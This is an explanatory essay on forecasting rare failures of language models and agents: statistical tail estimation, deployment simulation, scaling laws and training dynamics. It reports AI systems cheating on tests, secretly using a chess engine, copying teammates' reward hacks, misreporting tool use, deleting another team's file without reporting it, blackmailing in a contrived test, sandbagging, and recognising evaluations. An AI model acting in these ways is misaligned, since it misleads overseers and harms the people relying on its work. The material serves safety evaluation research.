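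Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because testers can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for inputs to arrive in real time. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, in which a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, so the test time drops to 1.3 years. But they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. For a language model, the checker is often a person or a second large model.

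### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Even when a test produces no failures, testers can estimate how likely each query was to cause one. Two queries may both get a refusal, but one might get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. For one particular harmful sentence, they can calculate it exactly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token, even if the model never writes the sentence.

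Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger set:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

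The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which makes the relationship in step 3 a straight line.

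This means that −ln p, where p is the worst query's elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or one in 460. For the worst of 100,000, it will be about one in 60.

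Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts presumably missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look safe. The simpler method underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the line through the ten highest scores.

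Most of these tests concerned one exact sentence for each substance. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword, such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas. These forecasts were much better, off by a factor of 1.5 on average.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 per cent.

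The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from 10,000 test queries to a billion real ones takes five. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that distance too. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature of the deep water. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, since many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and shallow measurements give no sign of it. A model might likewise have a small class of dangerous queries, perhaps in a rare language, that supplied none of the ten highest scores in the test.

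### Making rare failures more common

Testers can also look for failures deliberately, a practice called red teaming. It turns up worse failures than random testing does, but it doesn't establish how often they would occur, because the testers chose inputs that were likely to cause them. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. Testers draw outputs y from an altered model q that misbehaves often, and weight each by how much less likely it was under the original model p:

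P(B) = average of B(y) × p(y)/q(y) over outputs y drawn from q

B(y) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if not. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, applies this method, importance sampling, to harmful answers. According to the forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares importance sampling with estimates from a model's internal numbers.

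Another method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a threshold.
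3. Vary the kept prompts at random, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next threshold would be 20,000 or more. Then multiply the share of answers that reach 20,000 by 0.1 for every completed round.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about 33.5 per cent of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a runaway answer was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one runaway answer in the same number of runs.

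Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using 200 to 3,700 runs per estimate. On the same distribution of prompts, the open models' rates ranged from 0.13 per cent for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 100 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the limit on all 200 of its prompts. In four cases they also did enough plain sampling to check the method, and the results agreed, but they had no such check for the rarest events.

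A program generated the prompts in these tests, each 40 tokens long, by matching random numbers to the vocabulary of a small language model. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a hundredfold. For an older Nemotron model, the rate of runaway answers fell from 54.5 to 0.93 per cent. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts of what users will see. A failure rate depends on both the model and the input distribution, so it means little without a description of the inputs.

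Working upwards in stages requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of an answer, but many dangerous behaviours either happen or don't. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of an agent trying to break into a website, and tests methods that need only a yes-or-no label. Each method has to build a substitute model that shows a rare behaviour at least 10 per cent of the time, and in the same forms as the original model does.

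To know what those forms were, Xun and colleagues generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. From this billion responses they made 21 tasks, with behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese that occurred in between one in ten and one in 100,000 responses. They compared the substitute's examples, with distribution Q, to the original's, with distribution P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

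KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The measure of difference between the two distributions is zero if they are identical. No method was accurate with few runs. Writing special instructions for the model, or adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal states, stopped helping after about 100,000 runs. Training the model further on real examples of the behaviour overtook these methods after about a million runs, but most of those runs were used to find the examples, which the substitute was supposed to avoid.

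In one task, the model swears in about one in 18,000 responses when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. A substitute trained on real examples reached a divergence of 3.1 after 3.7 million runs. The substitute made with the best instruction reached 25.1 after 19,000 runs, so it was tens of billions of times less likely than the original to produce a typical real example. Spot checks on models with 27 and 31 billion weights, using only the methods that need fewer runs, also gave high divergences. Substitutes with a high divergence also produced less accurate importance-sampling estimates, so measuring rare yes-or-no behaviours still takes many runs.

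### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI doesn't have to invent test prompts, because it has records of what people asked its earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses these records to forecast the behaviour of a new model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
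2. Have the new model write the next response, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to such use of their data. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. They made the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

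Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For categories of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues could also compare the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in seven.

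The simple forecast that every rate would stay the same was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer on eight of those. People mainly need forecasts for changes of that size, though they can't know in advance which rates will change.

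The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference in the prompts. The error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. Without these differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5.

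Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found that the automated audit would have caught it before that model's release. This is limited evidence about what the audit would catch in general, because it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

An audit of about 700,000 responses from real conversations with GPT-5.4 could be expected to find any new behaviour that occurs in at least one in 35,000 responses (0.00286 per cent). This assumes that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average in the sample, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5 per cent. If there are up to ten new kinds of behaviour, the chance of missing any that are at least this common is at most 5 per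 cent. But a behaviour just below this limit could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. If a tester lets an unreleased agent act on live systems, the test may cause the harm it was supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the results of the agent's commands. They gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in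 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of them, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice the difference.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The increase is surprisingly small given that the conversations were two or three years old, although WildChat may work better for forecasting OpenAI's models than those of other companies.

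### When use differs from the test

Past conversations are a guide to future ones only while people use the model in much the same way. New products, world events and school holidays change what people ask. In the GPT-5 series, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's updates during deployment may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence about models that gain substantially new abilities or tools.

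Small changes to an agent's task can also change its behaviour a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A single cheating rate would have hidden these differences.

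In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess test measured its ability to play. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. Five games are too few for the rule of three, but solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, where p is the rate of engine use, gives an upper bound of 45 per cent. The same calculation for the first 20 games gives a lower bound of 86 per cent, so the definition almost certainly made a difference. Whether the first 20 games were cheating depends on what a reasonable player would take "your ability" to include, which these rates cannot settle.

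An agent's failure rate can also depend on other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, which is false when one failure makes others more likely. Ten thousand clean runs by isolated agents would be weak evidence about how the same number of agents would behave if they could see one another's work.

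### Evaluation awareness

A test can use typical requests and still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. "Large language models often know when they are being evaluated" (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

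Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They first had separate copies of the model read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations they misclassified did resemble tests, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

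A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's chains of thought. In two groups of tests for misbehaviour, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for misbehaviour in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of runs, respectively, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone would check or grade its work in 62 and 76 per cent of these test runs, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Williams and colleagues judged that such thoughts affected its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments.

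In simulated deployments, all three rates were much closer to those in real conversations, within a factor of 2.6. The prompts contain few signs of a test because real users wrote them for their own purposes. But two of the three measures depend on the chain of thought, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without writing about it. As models do more of their reasoning silently, a low rate on these two measures will be weaker evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

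Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. A model that treats a scenario as a game may cheat more than it would in real work. Testers cannot determine the size or direction of the error unless they can compare the test with real use, as OpenAI did after each release.

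### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave on its safety tests. For 20 models, it lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

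These rates are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. All the models faced the same ones, and chance can't plausibly explain a 62-point gap. The tests don't come from the models' developers, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Astra and Sol differ by only 0.3 points, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse their order.

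An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. Astra could average 0.8 per cent by cheating at that rate in every scenario, or by cheating in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the published rate. Results for single scenarios would help, but they are based on few runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and five runs without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 45 per cent, as in the chess experiment.

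The 0.8 per cent rate is also not a forecast of how often Astra will cheat in use. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, and did not draw them at random from real work. The rate in use may be lower if most real tasks offer no easy way to cheat. It may be higher for agents that work in teams, because Vaid's agents readily copied one another. A model may also have recognised the scenarios as tests.

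The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) expresses a natural inference from these results. Vaid found some evidence that cheating carries over between tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate cheat successfully, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with no such example in view, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none. But both problems were tests, and a model might cheat on a coding exercise and still refuse to falsify a hospital's records. To find out, testers would have to measure cheating in scenarios that the model takes to be real and serious, which are the hardest to build.

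## Forecasting behaviour from scale, training and other models

Behavioural tests need a finished model, and by then its developer has paid for the training and any dangerous ability is already present. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, makes such tests its second priority in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) but warns that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Forecasters try to predict a model's behaviour from smaller models, its results on other tasks, or the way it is trained.

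### Scaling laws

The most successful forecasts concern a language model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. It is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that this average falls along a smooth curve as the computation used in training grows. A common form of the curve is

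L(C) = E + kC^(−γ)

C is the amount of computation, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Forecasters fit E, k and γ to small models and extend the curve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, puts E at about 1.7, and its results imply a γ of about 0.15.

Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.2, which is 0.5 above E. Training with ten times as much computation multiplies that 0.5 by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, so the predicted loss is 2.05. With a thousand times as much, the predicted loss is 1.88. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation.

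But people deploy models for their abilities, which can be hard to predict even from a good forecast of the loss. One reason is that the loss averages over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 depends on long multiplication, a model that goes from hopeless on those tokens (a loss of 5) to perfect (a loss of 0) lowers its average loss by only 0.00005, which is too small a change to notice in the loss curve.

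Another reason is the way tests award marks. If an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a mark only when every token is correct, a model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p²⁰:

| Tokens correct (per cent) | Whole answers correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 80 | 1 |
| 90 | 12 |
| 95 | 36 |
| 98 | 67 |

The left column improves steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then shoots up.

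### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collects dozens of examples. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero for versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights, then rose sharply at that size. This raised a safety concern, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

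A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, reported that over 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence in a large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, one of which gave marks only for an exactly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

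Wei replied that people often care about exact answers, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. That seems fair, but the ability was still predictable, since someone who tracked the left column of the table could have calculated the right column. The mirage explanation is also incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, reports tasks on which models do no better than chance until their loss drops below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules.

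### Forecasting test scores

Forecasters have since turned Schaeffer's point into a method. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described one version in December 2024, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*:

1. Train a series of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's loss on the correct answers to one particular test from its size and the amount of text.
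3. Fit a second, S-shaped curve that predicts the score on the test from that loss.
4. Use the two curves in turn to forecast the score of a large model.

The small models took about 1 per cent of the computation needed for the two large ones, which had 7 and 13 billion weights. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the true scores on four multiple-choice tests. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, enough to hide the difference between one generation of models and the next.

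A broader reanalysis of published results, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025), found that scores followed a simple trend for only 39 per cent of tasks. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend completely. A good fit on one set of training data may therefore not hold for another.

Much of a recent model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, fits an S-shaped curve to scores from early in a training run and extends it to forecast later scores. The forecast was correct for a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours. The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, which is the easiest case to forecast.

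Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, forecast the weights themselves. They found that the most important part of the change in the weights follows nearly a straight line during training, in 13 models and with 10 training algorithms. By extending the line from a short early stretch, they obtained final weights that kept more than 96 per cent of the fully trained model's reasoning performance, up to 2.5 times faster. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the computational opacity of the result, because someone still has to run the model with the forecast weights to find out what it does.

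### Predicting success on a single task

Even a perfect forecast of a test score is little help to a user with one particular request. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. A system that fails on 10% of requests can be more useful than one that fails unpredictably on 5%, if users know in advance which requests the first system will fail on.

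An assessor is a second model that learns from a system's past results to predict whether the system will succeed on a new question. *100 Instances Is All You Need* (2024), by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, found that assessors predicted the results of new language models reasonably well when the test questions were drawn at random from the same pool as the questions the assessors had learned from, and much worse when they came from a different pool.

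Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to fix this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They reasoned that an assessor should look at what a question demands and ignore its wording, because the same demands turn up in new tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. Define 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description of every level.
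2. Have GPT-4o rate each question on every scale. The study used about 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests.
3. Run the models of interest on the questions and record which ones they answer correctly.
4. For each model, train a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees that vote, to predict success from the 18 ratings alone.

The ratings also give a profile of each model's abilities. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a reasoning ability of 4 should therefore usually answer a question rated 2 for reasoning correctly, unless the question is too demanding on another scale, and should usually fail one rated 5.

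According to Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, the predictions were right in about 88 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The method did better than assessors that used the text of the questions, especially on tasks and whole tests missing from the training data, where both were less accurate. An accuracy of 88 per cent is less impressive if a model usually succeeds, because predicting success every time would also be right in most cases.

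Another difficulty is that having a large model rate one question on 18 scales may well take more computation than having the target model answer it. The method saves computation only because the ratings can be reused for every other model. For a request that an agent will handle once, the method's advantage is that it gives a warning before the agent acts.

### Average skill and reliability

How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to whether it is safe to hand over to a language model, although people usually judge this way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

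Google's exam has 544 questions in families of four closely related versions. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Yet given several attempts, these five could solve every family at least once, so they had the ability but didn't always use it.

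Two models that each score 97 per cent on one try can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose one has a 3 per cent chance of failing each time it attempts any question, while the other always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions. Over four tries at each question, the first model is right every time on about 89 per cent of questions (0.97⁴), and the second on 97 per cent. The second is easier to predict because it fails consistently on the same questions. An assessor cannot predict when the first will fail, because its failures do not depend on the question.

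Real models are somewhere in between. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A crude rule of checking any answer that depends on the details of a picture would therefore cover most of the failures in this exam. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary use, because the exam was built from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Models should make fewer mistakes on an average easy question.

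### Models that predict models

A random forest given 18 numbers about a question predicts fairly well whether GPT-4o will answer it correctly, though the forest is far less capable than GPT-4o. This counts against Yampolskiy's argument that a predictor must be as capable as its target, unless the argument is limited to predicting exact decisions. The method relies on a capable model to rate the questions, but recognising that a question needs advanced physics is easier than answering it.

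Models can predict their own success to some extent. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of questions, but on new kinds the models had trouble matching them to their actual success rates. Agents are worse at predicting their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident about which tasks it would complete. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

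In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues compared how well models predict their own behaviour with how well other models predict it. They asked about properties of a model's hypothetical answers, such as the second character. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3 70B predicted these properties correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples, was right about Llama's answers 31.8 per cent of the time, so capability can't have been what mattered most. Binder and colleagues think Llama has some access to its own tendencies that another model can't get from examples. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a long story. A later study of 21 open models, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), found no such advantage in judgements about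 grammar.

A model's account of itself is also unreliable if the model might be deceptive. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a separate predictor on a very large number of experiments on the model it is to oversee. Each experiment is a short computer program that changes something about the model and measures the result. To look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), one program gives the model the same tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and compares the quality of the answers. The predictor learns to fill in missing parts of such experiments. It could then suggest the kinds of task on which the label would lower quality most.

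Running the program supplies the correct result, so the training data need no human labels. People can check the predictor's suggestions the same way instead of trusting it, which makes it most useful for deciding which tests to run. A reassuring prediction, such as "there is no task on which this model sandbags", is harder to check because one program can't confirm it. Steinhardt's research group, Transluce, published the proposal in July 2026 as a plan, with stages meant to show early whether it is working.

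### Predicting traits from training

If developers could predict how training shapes a model's character, they could avoid some bad behaviour instead of detecting it. One simple approach is to remove examples of the unwanted behaviour from the training data, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers written by another model, its teacher. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in one highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the traits, so they could not have predicted them by reading the data.

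A forecasting contest in autumn 2026 tested how well people and models can predict the side effects of training. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes how a research group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Entrants had to predict these changes before the data became public. They were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the effects is perfect and about 0 if it is no better than chance. Noise in the measurements limited the best possible score to 0.85. The 16 entries, including the organisers' own, scored between 0.19 and 0.36, so all of them beat chance but missed most of what could be predicted. The top entry left 672 predictions blank. If each blank counts as a prediction of no effect, its score falls to 0.28 and an entry based on human psychology leads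 with 0.30.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to forecast, because it works somewhat like natural selection. If attempts that show a trait earn more reward than attempts that don't, training makes the trait more common. A simple model from evolutionary biology predicts how fast the trait will spread from how common it is at the start and how much extra reward it brings:

f(t)/(1 − f(t)) = f(0)/(1 − f(0)) × e^(cAt)

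Here f(t) is the share of attempts that show the trait after t training steps, A is its reward advantage and c is a constant that reflects how strongly each step changes the model. Suppose the advantage is large enough that the left side, the odds of the trait, doubles every 100 steps. A trait that starts in one attempt in 1,000 will reach 3 per cent after 500 steps and 51 per cent after 1,000. One that starts in one attempt in a million will be at only 0.1 per cent after 1,000 steps, when a test would probably miss it, and will need another 1,000 to reach 51 per cent.

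The starting point therefore matters a lot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this in a simplified mathematical model, where traits that are already common tend to become even more common. Real training is more complicated, because a trait's advantage can change as the rest of the model's behaviour changes.

Safety researchers are particularly worried about reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly, whether or not this leads it to cheat. It might decide against faking the result of a software test only because a grader would probably notice. In that case it behaves as the developer wanted, and counting reward hacks would not show how it will behave when it expects no grader to look.

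On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why such traits spread. The framework breaks changes in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind them and quantifies each one, so that researchers can test arguments they could previously only debate. It predicts, for example, that more varied training with the same total computation favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

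The simple model above shows why. In a run of 1,000 training steps, two traits might each double their odds for every 100 steps in which they are useful. One is a trick that works in only one kind of task, and the other is the habit of working out what the grader wants, which helps in every task. If all the training uses one kind of task, the odds of both traits double ten times. If it is spread evenly over ten kinds, each with its own trick, each trick is useful for only 100 steps and its odds double once. The habit's odds still double ten times, so relative to each trick's they end up 512 times higher than with one kind of task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even a very rare reward-seeking tendency comes to dominate if training is varied enough.

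The evidence is stronger for the framework than for this particular prediction. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the decomposition on several real training set-ups and models, which supports using it to account for changes in traits. The claim that variety in training leads to reward-seeking in the largest models is an extrapolation, and the toy models can't confirm it because they assume much of the mechanism. An earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI gives more direct evidence, though about the amount of training rather than its variety. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that the grader favoured one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured.

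vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two results could both be right. If reward-seeking starts out rare and needs a long or varied run to take over, a smaller run might end before it becomes visible. But that explanation would fit almost any negative result, unless forecasters first work out how long and how varied a run has to be.

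## Proving properties of a network

Tests and forecasts can show that a failure is rare, but they can't show that it will never happen. Formal verification attempts this for an exactly stated property and set of inputs, using programs called verifiers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the problem for a network f as

f(x) ∉ S for every x in X

where X is the set of inputs and S is the set of outputs that would violate the property. The proof works from the weights, so nobody has to run the network on each input, and X can contain infinitely many of them.

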